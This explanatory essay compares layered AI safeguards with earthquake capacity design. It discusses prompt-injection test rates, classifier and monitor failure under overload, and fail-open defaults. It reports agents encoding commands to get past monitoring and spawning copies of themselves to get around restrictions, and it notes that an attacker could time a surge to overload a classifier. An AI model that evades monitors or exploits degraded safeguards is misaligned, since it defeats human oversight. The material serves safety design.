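# Choosing which safeguard fails first in layered AI control systems

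## The layers that guard an AI system and what overloads them

A safeguard stack is the set of protective layers around one AI system. Developers build such stacks because no single layer stops everything. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will sometimes comply, a filter will sometimes pass what it should block, and a person who approves actions all day will stop reading them. Each layer can also handle only so much before it slows down, makes more mistakes or stops working. In principle, a designer could decide beforehand which layer should reach its limit first and what should happen then. Structural engineers use a method called capacity design to make that decision for buildings in earthquakes. Whether designers of AI systems can do the same is an open question.

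The layers are easiest to see around a coding agent. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. The model plans a step, the tools carry it out, and the model reads the result before planning the next step. A coding agent's tools include the command line, so its mistakes affect real files and servers.

### One deletion, layer by layer

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account by the AI company Anthropic of the safeguards around its coding agent, Claude Code, includes examples adapted from a log of real incidents. In one, a developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches". In git, the version control system that most programmers use, a branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches are stored on the developer's own machine and others on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks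 those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them.

The model itself is the first layer. Developers train models to decline harmful requests and to ignore hostile instructions hidden in the material they process. This training is meant to prevent harm before it happens, but how well it protects varies a great deal between models. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from the testing firm Trajectory Labs, which planted malicious instructions in 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times. With the permission checks switched off, 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks had been tuned on an older Anthropic model. In the branch deletion, though, the model has little to refuse, because nobody has asked for harm. The agent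 has misjudged how far its instructions reach, and it would rely on the same judgement to decide whether to refuse.

Fixed rules come next, and they also act before the command runs. A rule compares the proposed command with a list, then allows it, blocks it or sends it on. A rule against deleting anything on the shared server would stop the agent here. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, includes a test of simple rules like this. Software intercepts each tool call and passes it, blocks it or returns a correction, such as a note that a required parameter is missing, so that the agent can revise its plan and try again. Rules take little computation and give the same answer every time, but a rule that matches the command as written may miss the same deletion inside a script.

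If the rules don't settle whether an action is allowed, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the action and decides before it runs. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. Anthropic designed this layer to block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is destructive and irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

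If the classifier lets the deletion through anyway, a monitor can still detect it. This kind of monitor is a model that reads the transcript, the record of a session, after the agent has acted. OpenAI runs one over its internal coding agents. When the company described the system, GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among its most powerful models, was reading 99.9% of internal coding traffic, including the agents' commands and written reasoning, and people reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. The monitor had caught agents encoding commands to get them past monitoring and calling further copies of themselves to get around restrictions, but it had found no sabotage or scheming. It also flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, though this is a weak test because nobody had designed those cases to escape detection. A review within half an hour would be too late to prevent the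 loss of the branches, but perhaps early enough to restore them if a colleague still has a copy.

A person can review the agent's action before or after it happens. In the first case, the agent pauses and asks the developer to approve the command; in the second, someone reads what the monitor flagged. Escalation means passing a case to a slower or more careful layer, often a person. The last layer is shutdown, the power to end the session or withdraw the agent's access. Shutdown prevents further deletions but doesn't restore the branches already deleted.

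Real stacks have more parts than these six. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, attaches controls to every stage of an agent's work: filters on its inputs, checks on its plan, permission gates and sandboxes (sealed-off environments) around its actions, anomaly detection afterwards, and tamper-evident logs throughout. A slow check delays the work if it comes before an action, but if it comes afterwards, the work continues and any damage goes unnoticed for longer.

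### Volume, difficulty and outage

A layer's load is the requests, proposed actions, alerts or hard cases it must handle in a given time. A layer is overloaded when it cannot handle its load at its normal quality. This can happen when there are too many cases or when the cases are too hard. An outage, in which the layer returns no answer, has the same effect as reducing its capacity to zero.

Human reviewers tend to miss more dangerous requests as volume grows. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than a developer with something to lose, but that would not explain why they did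 worse as the prompts piled up. Overloaded software tends to make decisions later, not worse. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design for policing agents' tool calls from inside an operating system, has a single queue for safety decisions, so one busy agent can fill it and delay decisions about a more privileged agent. Both problems can occur when many agents work together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts among the dangers oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

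Overload from difficulty is harder to spot, because the layer still returns its verdicts on time. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had let through and found that in most cases the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user wrote "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, a command that can overwrite shared history. Running more copies of the classifier would clear a backlog, but the copies would presumably repeat the mistake. Difficulty can overload human reviewers too. Reid and colleagues warn that messages between agents may drift beyond what humans can read, in which case even a single transcript would overload a reviewer who had hours to read it.

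Outages often have ordinary causes. Anthropic's error reference for Claude Code lists rate limits, overload, server errors, time-outs and lost connections among the reasons the classifier may return no verdict. In earlier versions, an expired login token made every request to the classifier fail, and Claude Code denied every action that needed a check until it had a new token. A classifier that receives too many requests also begins to time out, so a surge of harmless work can take a safeguard out of service.

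### Failing open, failing closed and falling back

When a layer cannot check an action, the system still has to do something with that action. The layer fails closed if the system refuses the action, and fails open if the system lets it go ahead unchecked. If another layer or mode takes over, that is called a fallback.

All three are in commercial use. Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service through which businesses use OpenAI's models, fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request completes without filtering if the filter is down or too slow. Claude Code fails closed when its classifier is unavailable, but when a session is too long for the classifier to read, it can fall back on asking the user, if one is present. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture for systems of agents that includes other fallbacks, such as simple local rules when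 a remote model is unavailable.

Whether anyone notices a failure matters just as much. A failure is visible if it produces a signal that reaches someone who can act on it, and silent if it does not. The Azure failure is nearly silent. The unfiltered reply carries the same success code as a filtered one, and the only trace is an error entry inside the filter results. An application that doesn't check for that entry will treat the reply as filtered. A system can also fail open visibly. According to Anthropic, when a helper agent has finished its task and the classifier is unavailable to review the work, Claude Code still delivers the helper's report, but adds a note to verify the work before acting on it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* makes recording a degraded mode part of the design, so that nobody mistakes that mode for normal operation.

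A fail-closed rule covers only the failures that the system can detect. In *Governed MCP*, the rule applies when the model that scores tool calls is unavailable. It does not apply when the model returns a well-formed but wrong score, so the design then relies on a calibration check at start-up and a further layer of policy. Difficulty is the most dangerous of the three loads because it is the hardest to notice. An outage leaves an answer missing, and high volume makes a queue grow, at least where software does the checking, but a layer given cases too hard for it returns verdicts that look like any others.

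Failing closed does not guarantee safety either. Refusing to delete a branch causes only a short delay, but refusing the second half of a database migration may leave the data in a worse state than either finishing or never starting. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a study of protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, treats a protective function as fail-safe only relative to one specified sequence of hazards, so no component is fail-safe in itself. For example, dumping the collider's beam interrupts one danger but is itself a violent physical process.

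### Defence in depth, and the order it leaves open

The usual argument for stacking layers is defence in depth, the principle that a system should have several protections so that it stays safe when some of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts this with the search for a single technique dependable enough on its own. In its example, one technique that fails once in a hundred times leaves a risk of 0.01, while ten less reliable techniques that each fail once in ten times leave a combined risk of 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. The second figure assumes that the failures are independent and that harm requires all ten techniques to fail at once.

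That proviso is crucial, because if one trick defeats all ten layers, the ten are no better than one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds a similar weakness in the popular "Swiss cheese model", in which each layer is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. The weakness is that the model treats failures as random. Designers who follow defence in depth therefore want multiple layers of different kinds. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* adds diagnostics, which reveal a layer that has degraded unnoticed, and logic that withdraws permission to continue when the system cannot show that its protection is in place.

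A designer could follow all of this advice and still not know which layer will fail first under heavy load. In an invented example, the coding agent's stack now serves a whole company. Its classifier can review 600 actions a minute, a surge brings 900, and one action in a thousand is dangerous. If the classifier fails closed, the system refuses 300 actions a minute, almost all of them harmless. Work stalls, engineers complain, and somebody investigates within minutes. If it fails open, 300 actions a minute run without review, including about 18 dangerous ones an hour, and nobody complains because no work is delayed. The two outcomes differ only in how the classifier is set to fail, and the designer may well have inherited that setting as a default rather than chosen it.

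Sending the excess actions to human reviewers would avoid both outcomes only if there were enough reviewers. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action handles two a minute, so the excess would take 150 reviewers. With fewer, the overload moves to the human layer, and the studies of permission prompts suggest how overloaded reviewers would respond.

Ordinary software engineering has a way to handle overload caused by sheer volume. *HiLO* (2026) describes a system at Microsoft's search engine Bing, where adding more spare capacity is not feasible and surges arrive faster than people can respond. The system maps each state of overload to a preset level of service for every participating component. In effect, Bing's engineers have written down an order of failure, the sequence in which parts give way as load rises. Their problem is easier than that of AI control because a degraded safeguard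 may let something dangerous happen, not just return poorer search results.

Capacity design deals with parts whose failure can kill. A limited search of the literature up to December 2026 found no work that applies it by name to AI safeguards. The closest work it found is *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025), which applies fail-safe design, firebreaks and other engineering strategies to systems built on language models. Asking which AI safeguard should fail first therefore means combining research on structures with research on AI safety, and the structural research offers no single method to copy. In *Hierarchical structures for a robustness-oriented capacity design* (2015), Masoero, Wittel and colleagues simulated building frames that suddenly lose columns and arrived at design principles that seem to conflict with those for earthquakes.

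## How engineers make a building yield in a chosen place

In capacity design for earthquakes, engineers assume that a severe earthquake will damage the building, and they choose where. In an ordinary concrete frame, columns hold up beams and beams hold up floors. A damaged beam may leave one floor sagging, but if the columns of a storey fail, everything above them can come down. Engineers therefore design the beam ends to yield first, and make the columns, joints and foundations stronger than they need to be to withstand the largest forces the beams can transmit. The beam ends are the fuse element, the part chosen to yield first so that the damage stays there and people can see it.

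A steel bar stretched slightly springs back when the load is removed. If it is stretched past its yield point, it stays longer but still carries load. When the steel bars inside the end of a concrete beam yield, the beam turns at that point like a very stiff hinge, which engineers call a plastic hinge.

Engineers accept this damage because preventing it would take so much strength. John Hollings, a consulting engineer in New Zealand, calculated in *Reinforced Concrete Seismic Design* (1968) that a building meant to spring back undamaged from the design earthquake could need 5 to 10 times the strength that the building code required. Most buildings would therefore yield somewhere. Until about the mid-1970s, designers made each part strong enough for the calculated forces and left to chance where the building would yield, according to Park (2003) in *Some Controversial Aspects of the Seismic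 Design of Reinforced Concrete Building Structures*.

### Glass, lead and a chain

Hollings asked the audience to imagine a building made of glass with hinges of lead. He argued that concrete is essentially brittle, like glass, but that even a glass building could survive an earthquake if lead hinges did all the bending. Once every hinge had formed, they would act as "a system of fuses". A bigger earthquake would turn the hinges further, but it could not raise the forces in the glass between them.

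Historians disagree about how much of Hollings's method was new. *Capacity design* (Fardis, 2018) traces the basic concept to a 1961 American book by John Blume, Nathan Newmark and Leo Corning, and to recommendations by Californian engineers that Hollings quoted. Robert Park, a professor at Canterbury, called the idea Hollings's "brainchild" in the interviews published as *Robert Park and Thomas Paulay* (Reitherman, 2006). Reitherman had reread the 1961 book and found only a passing remark that one column in a worked example had a larger safety margin than the beam it supported. The two accounts are compatible if the Americans supplied the underlying ideas and Hollings turned them into a procedure.

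The name "capacity design" apparently came from the team that designed New Zealand's public buildings under Otto Glogau at the Ministry of Works. In 1972 one of its engineers used the name in the title of a paper on the office's practice. Park and a Canterbury colleague, Thomas Paulay, had become interested in the problem in the 1960s, when they advised on a bank tower in Wellington and concluded that nobody knew enough to design it in concrete with confidence. The tower was built in steel instead, and they went on to develop the method through laboratory tests and a 1975 textbook. New Zealand's general design standard recommended capacity design in 1976, and its concrete standard followed in 1982. Plummer, in *Wellington*, names the Jerningham Apartments of 1968, engineered by Hollings's practice, as the method's first use, though Plummer works for that practice's successor.

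Paulay explained the method with a chain. If someone pulls on a chain hard enough, its weakest link gives way first. If that link is brittle, it snaps without warning, but if it is ductile, it stretches, and while it stretches, no other link has to carry more force than it does. The other links can therefore be brittle, provided that each is stronger than the ductile link at its strongest. Paulay's 1988 review, *Seismic Design in Reinforced Concrete*, traces the term "capacity design" to this comparison of strengths, or capacities, along the chain.

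### Beams that yield and columns that don't

The designer first chooses a mechanism, the pattern of hinges that lets the whole frame sway. Designers prefer hinges to form at the ends of the beams on every floor and at the feet of the ground-floor columns. They avoid a mechanism with hinges at the top and bottom of all the columns in one storey.

Suppose an earthquake pushes the roof of a ten-storey building 300 mm further sideways than the frame can go without yielding. If the beams yield on every floor, each storey provides about 30 mm of that extra movement, but if only the ground-floor columns yield, they must provide all 300 mm while holding up the building. Hollings also pointed out that beam damage is easier to repair, because a beam supports much less of the building than a column does. Park describes two exceptions in the New Zealand rules. Columns may yield in buildings of one or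 two storeys and in the top storey of taller ones, where the hinges don't have to turn as far. In some tall frames with long beams, a few interior columns may also yield if the others remain elastic and keep the storey upright.

Next the designer works out the exact arrangement of steel inside the hinges. Hollings recommended equal amounts of steel in the top and bottom of the beam, with closely spaced steel binding to stop the compressed concrete from bursting. The steel should also be able to carry the whole shear force, which tends to slide one slice of the beam past the next, because cracked concrete can't be relied on to carry it. Hollings thought these precautions were cheap because the hinges make up a tiny part of a building's volume.

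Ductility is the ability to go on deforming past the yield point without losing strength. Engineers express it as the ductility factor, usually written μ:

μ = maximum displacement / displacement at first yield

A frame that first yields at a displacement of 50 mm and is pushed to 250 mm in an earthquake reaches a ductility factor of 5. Park gives 5 or 6 as the usual design value for ductile concrete buildings in New Zealand, 2 or 3 for buildings of limited ductility, and 1.25 for those meant to respond almost elastically.

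The amount of strength that ductility can replace depends on how the structure moves. Hollings used two rules of thumb. The first assumes that a yielding building moves about as far as one that never yields, so a building with a fifth of the strength needed to stay elastic must have a ductility factor (μ) of 5. The second assumes that both buildings must absorb the same energy. Equating the areas under their force-displacement curves gives μ = (R² + 1) / 2, where R is the strength needed to stay elastic divided by the actual strength. For R = 5, μ is 13, far more than most concrete frames could supply. Hollings tended to prefer the first rule for ordinary concrete frames and the second for prestressed concrete.

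The protection ductility gives also depends on each push being brief. An earthquake shakes a building back and forth, so each push ends before the hinges turn too far. Reitherman suggested to Park that ductility would not protect a building if the ground accelerated it in one direction for five or ten seconds, and Park agreed.

### What a yielding beam passes on

The designer has to work out the largest force that the hinges can transfer to the rest of the frame. This force depends on overstrength, the amount by which a part's real strength exceeds its nominal design strength. Overstrength is normally welcome, but it is dangerous in a fuse element because a beam that yields at a higher load than intended transfers more force to everything connected to it.

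Several kinds of overstrength can add up in one beam. Steel mills sell bars by a minimum yield strength, and most bars exceed it. Steel also gets stronger as it stretches well past yield, which engineers call strain hardening. Builders may use larger bars than the design requires because those are the sizes available. Park estimated that the real bending strength of parts of a structure could easily be 50% to 100% above the strength assumed in design, a figure that includes the safety margins codes build into design strength. Paulay put the usual overstrength factor, measured against nominal strength, at 1.25 to 1.60.

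Take an invented beam 6 m long between hinges, with a nominal bending strength of 400 kilonewton-metres (kNm) at each end. A kilonewton (kN) is roughly the weight of 100 kg, and a kilonewton-metre is the turning effect of that force acting one metre from the pivot. When the frame sways, both ends of the beam resist turning in the same rotational direction. The shear force that balances them is the sum of the two end moments divided by the length:

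- At nominal strength: (400 + 400) / 6 = 133 kN
- At an overstrength of 1.35: (540 + 540) / 6 = 180 kN

The beam must therefore have a shear strength of at least 180 kN, plus enough to carry the weight of the floor. If a designer provided only 133 kN for the earthquake and the bars turned out 35% stronger than their nominal value, the beam could crack diagonally and suffer a brittle shear failure before its ends yielded.

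This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the earthquake. A stronger earthquake turns the hinges further and may eventually use up their ductility, but it can't push the end moments above 540 kNm if the overstrength estimate is right. This is useful because estimates of seismic hazard change. Blackbourn (2023), in *Capacity Design of Nominally Ductile Shear Wall Systems in New Zealand*, calls the country's revised seismic hazard model a timely reminder of how critical capacity design is, even for buildings designed to yield very little.

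Engineers need to choose the length used in the shear calculation as carefully as the strength. Armstrong's 1972 Ministry of Works paper, *Capacity Design of Reinforced Concrete Frames for Ductile Earthquake Performance*, recommended shortening the length by half the beam's depth for each hinge, because yielding spreads inwards from the ends. For a beam 0.6 m deep with a hinge at each end, the length falls from 6 m to 5.4 m and the shear rises from 180 to 200 kN.

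Unneeded strength in a beam is expensive for the same reason. Paulay noted that a stronger beam needs stronger columns, which may need stronger foundations. The problem is worst in low buildings with long spans, where the beams must be strong just to hold up the floors. In his 1978 paper *An Application of Capacity Design Philosophy to Gravity Load Dominated Ductile Reinforced Concrete Frames*, Paulay warned that applying the method blindly to such buildings leads to "absurd conservatism". He proposed an upper limit for ordinary buildings of roughly three and a half times the earthquake load in the code. He argued that a frame that strong would yield so little that some yielding in its columns would be tolerable.

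### How much stronger the columns must be

Most codes express the rule for columns as a ratio. At each joint, the designer divides the combined bending strength of the columns above and below by that of the beams on either side. Park gives the minimum ratio as 1.2 in the American concrete code and 1.3 in Eurocode 8, the European standard for earthquake design. India's standard requires 1.4, according to InfraLens' *IS 13920 2016*. The European figure comes from the first generation of Eurocodes. The British standards body has issued a new part for buildings and will withdraw the old British edition on 30 March 2028 (BSI, 2026).

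New Zealand's standard, as Park described it, multiplies the column moments calculated for the design earthquake by at least 1.9, or by at least 2.2 where frames run in both directions. These figures are not comparable with the American 1.2, which is a minimum ratio between two strengths rather than a multiplier on a calculated demand.

The minimum ratios in different codes are not directly comparable. Vijayanarayanan, Goswami and Murty (2017), in *Simple Linear Elastic Static Analysis Procedure to Attain Desired Collapse Mechanism*, found values from 1.0 to 1.4 and listed eight ways in which the provisions differ. For example, codes differ in whether they use nominal strengths, reduced design strengths or overstrengths, and in whether they count the floor slab as part of the beam. A ratio of 1.0 that includes the beam's overstrength may therefore be stricter than a ratio of 1.2 based on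 nominal strengths.

The beam from the earlier example shows why a low ratio is risky. With one such beam on each side of a joint, the nominal beam strengths add up to 800 kNm, so a ratio of 1.2 requires columns with a combined strength of 960 kNm. But the beams can deliver 1,080 kNm at overstrength. The real columns will probably also be stronger than their nominal figure, but the designer has no guarantee of this.

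The columns don't always share this moment equally either. If the column above the joint and the one below each take half, each resists 540 kNm. A tall building can also whip, with its upper and lower parts moving in opposite directions, and for a moment one column might take 70%, or 756 kNm. To allow for such effects, Paulay multiplied the overstrength by a dynamic factor:

required strength of the strong link = dynamic factor × overstrength factor × strength assigned to the weak link

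The dynamic factor for columns ranged from 1.3 to 1.9. Shaking at an angle to the building's main axes loads the columns further. Armstrong calculated that a building pushed to four times its yield displacement, in a direction 15 degrees from one main axis, would also yield along the other. The beams in both directions then load the column together. If each direction delivers 1,080 kNm, the combined moment on the column's diagonal is about 1,530 kNm.

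Researchers still disagree about what ratio of column strength to beam strength is enough. Park cites a simulation study of three- and six-storey frames in which a ratio of 1.2 gave about a 90% probability that a whole storey of columns would yield, and concludes from its results that the ratio should be about 2. Vijayanarayanan and colleagues support 2.4 to 2.8. They argue that a beam's overstrength is 1.5 to 2 times its design strength, and that the column needs another 50% for dynamic effects. Other simulations that Park cites showed that New Zealand could lower its dynamic factor somewhat without whole storeys of columns yielding.

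Columns can yield without the building collapsing, which may explain why codes with low ratios have still done some good. Vijayanarayanan and colleagues cite studies that put the probability of collapse at 4–5% for buildings that met the strong-column criterion and 40–50% for those that did not. Armstrong saw "a very real possibility" that columns would yield despite the precautions, so he required designers to detail them for ductility as well.

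### Fuses that engineers can replace

A beam end is an awkward place for yielding because it is also part of the floor, so some buildings have separate members that yield instead. One is the buckling-restrained brace, a diagonal member developed in Japan in the 1980s. An ordinary slender brace yields when stretched but buckles sideways when compressed. A buckling-restrained brace has a steel core inside a concrete-filled casing, with a gap or coating between them so that the core can slide. The casing keeps the core straight, so the core yields in both tension and compression. The designer makes the connections and columns strong enough to carry the force from the core, including its overstrength.

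An eccentrically braced frame is designed to yield in a short segment of beam called the link, which lies between the end of a diagonal brace and either the column or another brace. The engineer sizes the braces, the columns and the rest of the beam to remain elastic when the link yields. In some designs the link is bolted in so that a crew can replace it after an earthquake.

Bridge columns can have replaceable fuses too. *Beyond Ductility* (Mander, 2004) describes experiments in which short, thinner steel bars determined where the column would yield. Couplers joined these bars to the main reinforcement. In tests at one-third scale, researchers repaired and retested one specimen some 19 times, and the damage always stayed in the replaceable zone. Mander noted that a real structure would be harder to repair if it were left leaning.

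Electrical engineers also choose an order of failure, grading fuses and circuit breakers so that the one nearest a fault trips first. If an appliance short-circuits, the fuse in its plug should blow before the breaker for the whole floor, so that only the appliance loses power. This works because each device further upstream needs more current or more time to trip, but it can fail if the fault current is large enough to trip several devices at once. Unlike an electrical fuse, which stops carrying current when it blows, a structural fuse has to keep carrying load after it yields, because people are still in the building.

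### How real buildings upset the order

The floor slab was one of the first things designers had to add to the calculation. Builders usually cast the slab and beam together, so when the top of the beam stretches near a column, the steel in the slab stretches too and helps resist the bending. Park reports that this can raise the beam's strength in that direction to about 1.3 times what its own bars provide. In the invented beam, one end could then reach 702 kNm while the other, where the bottom stretches, stays at 540 kNm, and the shear would rise from 180 to 207 kN. New Zealand's rules came to require designers to count the slab bars within a set distance of the beam.

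A change in the steel supply can have the same effect without anyone altering the drawings. The usual New Zealand overstrength factor was 1.25, but early results for Grade 500, a newer, stronger steel, suggested about 1.4. Park disliked Grade 500 for beams partly for that reason. By the time of Reitherman's interviews, the country's only manufacturer had stopped making the intermediate grade, so designers had to choose between Grade 500 and the much weaker Grade 300.

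Steel can also change after the building is finished. Once a bar has yielded, a process called strain ageing can, over time, raise its yield strength and make it more brittle. Armstrong worried about the brittleness and advised against using a susceptible grade of steel where beams were meant to yield. The added strength matters too, because a beam that yielded in one earthquake may pass on more force in the next and have less ductility left.

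Strengthening the wrong part can itself cause a failure. Hollings showed photographs of elevated water tanks after an earthquake. Their designer had made the connections between beams and columns too strong for the beam ends to yield, so nearly every beam failed in shear near its middle. One tank collapsed. Armstrong noted that a column can also weaken, because its outer layer of concrete may fall off next to a yielding beam. This can move the hinge into the column, so he calculated the column's strength from its core alone.

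Floors can fail even when the beams yield as intended. A beam gets longer as its ends crack and its bars stretch, and this pushes the columns apart. Precast floor units that rest on narrow ledges may then lose their support or tear away from the frame. Mander wrote in 2004 that the interaction between floors and frames still left "a lot to be desired", even in frames that followed the principles of capacity design. Designers had limited the force that the yielding beams could pass on, but they also needed to allow for the beams' movement.

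### Christchurch and the cost of success

A severe earthquake on 22 February 2011 tested capacity design in Christchurch, the city where Park and Paulay had developed it. Pettinga, Hori and colleagues (2020), in *Japanese and New Zealand Buildings*, concluded that buildings designed to the modern code had generally met its aim of protecting life. Owners still demolished many modern buildings that had kept their occupants alive, because repairs were expensive and it was hard to establish how much more stretching the yielded steel could take.

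An earlier, less demanding earthquake in September 2010 had already damaged buildings in central Christchurch. The shaking there was well below the level at which the building code aimed only to protect life, yet Pettinga and colleagues describe the amount of light to moderate structural damage as "disconcerting". They blame how engineers had detailed the buildings and how flexible the frames were. A fuse that yields in a moderate earthquake may protect the columns, but the owner then has to repair it.

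Engineers had expected some of this. Park warned in 2003 that a building could still be standing and be a total economic loss, and he thought most owners didn't know this. A year later, Mander estimated that an ordinary ductile concrete building had roughly a 3% chance of collapsing in the design earthquake, but that about 75% of such buildings would suffer structural damage.

Japan offers a partial alternative to capacity design, which its rules do not enforce. Japanese designers usually begin by limiting how far a building moves in a moderate earthquake and then check its safety in a severe one, which makes the building stiffer and stronger. New Zealand engineers who visited Kumamoto after two large earthquakes in 2016 saw much less damage than in Christchurch. The comparison is loose because the earthquakes and the buildings both differed. In Pettinga and colleagues' own studies of steel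 frames, the Japanese designs did better in moderate shaking but about the same in severe shaking. Still, the comparison suggests that a building needs to be strong enough not to yield often, even if engineers have chosen where it yields.

### What the method relies on

Capacity design relies on four conditions, and buildings do not meet all of them equally well.

The designer needs to know an upper bound on the force the fuse passes on. For a beam, this depends on the amount of steel and the greatest strength that grade of steel is likely to have. Without such a bound, the designer can't tell how strong to make the next part, and the same would apply to the cases one AI safeguard sends to another. The slab and the newer steel show that the bound can be wrong even after decades of research, though in both cases engineers could measure the error and correct it.

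They could do so because they could measure the strength of a building's parts. A laboratory can pull a steel bar until it breaks, or bend a full-size beam back and forth until it fails. Park's overstrength factor of 1.25 came from a statistical analysis of New Zealand steel. It was useful because the bars on a building site resembled those in the sample. Whole buildings are harder to test, which is partly why the trouble with floors took longer to emerge.

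This approach also requires that the load not be aimed at the building's weak points. An earthquake may shake a building along its weakest diagonal, but only by chance, so engineers can treat bad combinations of shaking probabilistically and cover them with a dynamic factor. Someone attacking an AI system, however, can look for the layer that the designer left weak.

Finally, the damage has to be visible. Cracked concrete at the beam ends shows inspectors that the building has yielded, and they know where to look because the designer chose where it would yield. However, the Christchurch earthquakes showed that even when inspectors can see that a bar has yielded, they cannot tell by looking how much ductility it has left for the next earthquake.

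## Measuring how each layer gives way under load

A designer can test a safeguard much as a laboratory tests a beam, by raising the load past the normal limit and plotting how much protection remains. Two safeguards that score the same at ordinary load may fail very differently, with one losing a little protection at each increase and the other holding steady until it suddenly stops working. The designer also needs to know whether anyone would notice the failure, because an unnoticed one can last as long as the load does.

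### Ductility outside structures

Engineers have borrowed the language of materials for other systems before. Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh (1999), in *Brittle System Analysis*, tried to define brittleness for systems such as communications networks. They plot a system's performance against a parameter such as traffic, which has a tolerance, the range in which the system should work normally. Hardness is the level of performance within tolerance, and ductility is the level outside it. Brittleness is the ratio between them:

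brittleness = hardness / ductility

The paper also weights the two levels by how often the system operates at each. For a safeguard, if a blocked action is worth the same at any load, the formula becomes:

average protection = (share of dangerous cases within the limit × normal block rate) + (share beyond the limit × overloaded block rate)

Suppose classifier A blocks 95% of dangerous actions normally and 20% when overloaded, while classifier B blocks 85% normally and 70% when overloaded. Brittleness, the normal rate divided by the overloaded rate, is 4.75 for A and 1.2 for B. A still blocks more overall if fewer than one in six dangerous actions arrive during an overload. At one in six, both block 82.5%, and above that B blocks more. This comparison assumes overloads happen by chance, but an attacker who could cause a surge would wait until A was down to 20%.

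The ratio also doesn't measure how well a layer works at ordinary load. A layer that blocks 5% of dangerous actions at any load has a brittleness of 1, and so does one that blocks 95%. *Robust Design in Systems Physics* (Klishin, Kirkley and colleagues, 2018) treats the two properties separately. It calls a design strong if it takes a large outside push to turn it into a different type of design, and ductile if it can shift a long way before that happens. Its example is the placing of equipment in a ship's hull, where the push comes from changes to the specification and not from operating load, so its calculations don't carry over to safeguards. The distinction still applies, so a designer should record separately how well a layer works at ordinary load and how much of that performance it keeps under overload.

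The performance curve is the part of *Brittle System Analysis* that a designer can measure. Much of the rest is metaphor. Stress in a steel bar is force per unit of area, which a laboratory can measure, but the paper defines stress as the amount by which any parameter exceeds its tolerance, whatever its units. It uses plastic strain, the permanent stretching of a metal, to mean damage that a system can't recover from in one passage and the system's ability to adapt in another, which is nearly the opposite.

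David Woods and John Wreathall applied the analogy to organisations in a chapter that *Fundamental*, a Kitchen Soap blog post about web engineering, quotes at length. They plot the demand on an organisation on the vertical axis and how far it stretches to meet that demand on the horizontal axis. At first the organisation stretches evenly, because its plans, staff and training cover the demand. Past that region gaps appear, and people fill them with extra work and improvised methods. If demand keeps growing, they run out of ways to compensate and the organisation fails.

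Nobody can draw this curve from data as a laboratory does for steel, because "stretch" has no unit. The account of people filling gaps is more useful because it explains why a limit can be hard to see coming. Kitchen Soap describes operations teams whose efforts to fill gaps stayed largely invisible until they burned out. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, later proposed something closer to a measurement. Saturation is the share of a system's capacity to respond that current events have used up, and the risk of saturation compares the remaining capacity with what ongoing and upcoming events will need. A reviewer who can handle 120 alerts an hour and receives 90 can take 30 more, so an extra 60 an hour would be too many. Woods warns that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, and that the limit itself moves.

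Under any of these definitions, an overloaded safeguard differs from a yielding beam. The beam keeps its strength and limits the force it passes on, whereas the safeguard usually gets worse at its job while cases keep coming. At best, it still provides reduced protection, and only a test can show how much.

A load test has to track both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. If a classifier that fails closed stops responding, the system refuses everything, so the miss rate falls to zero while the false alarm rate rises to 100%. A plot of the miss rate alone would make the outage look like an improvement. Volume, difficulty and session length also need separate curves, because a layer may hold up well against one and badly against another.

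### Human reviewers

Anthropic's permission prompt study, published in August 2026, comes close to a load test of human reviewers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Each session included one dangerous command, which didn't run even if the tester approved it.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Another 110 got past both. The classifier's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length, while the testers' fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

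By the late stage, then, the testers caught dangerous commands at less than a third of their starting rate. But even testers who had seen few prompts approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only a small part of the misses. On this evidence, shorter shifts might bring a tired reviewer back to catching 17% of them, but no more.

The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and the study has other limits. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, part of the decline reflects who they were rather than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers behind either figure. If the late group had 100 people, five blocked commands would be consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. The published results also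 leave out how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in these sessions.

Anthropic was studying its own product and made the classifier the default a week after publishing the results. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be sampling error, but its size may depend on which dangerous commands the study used.

Data from real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 and had a model grade them for harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

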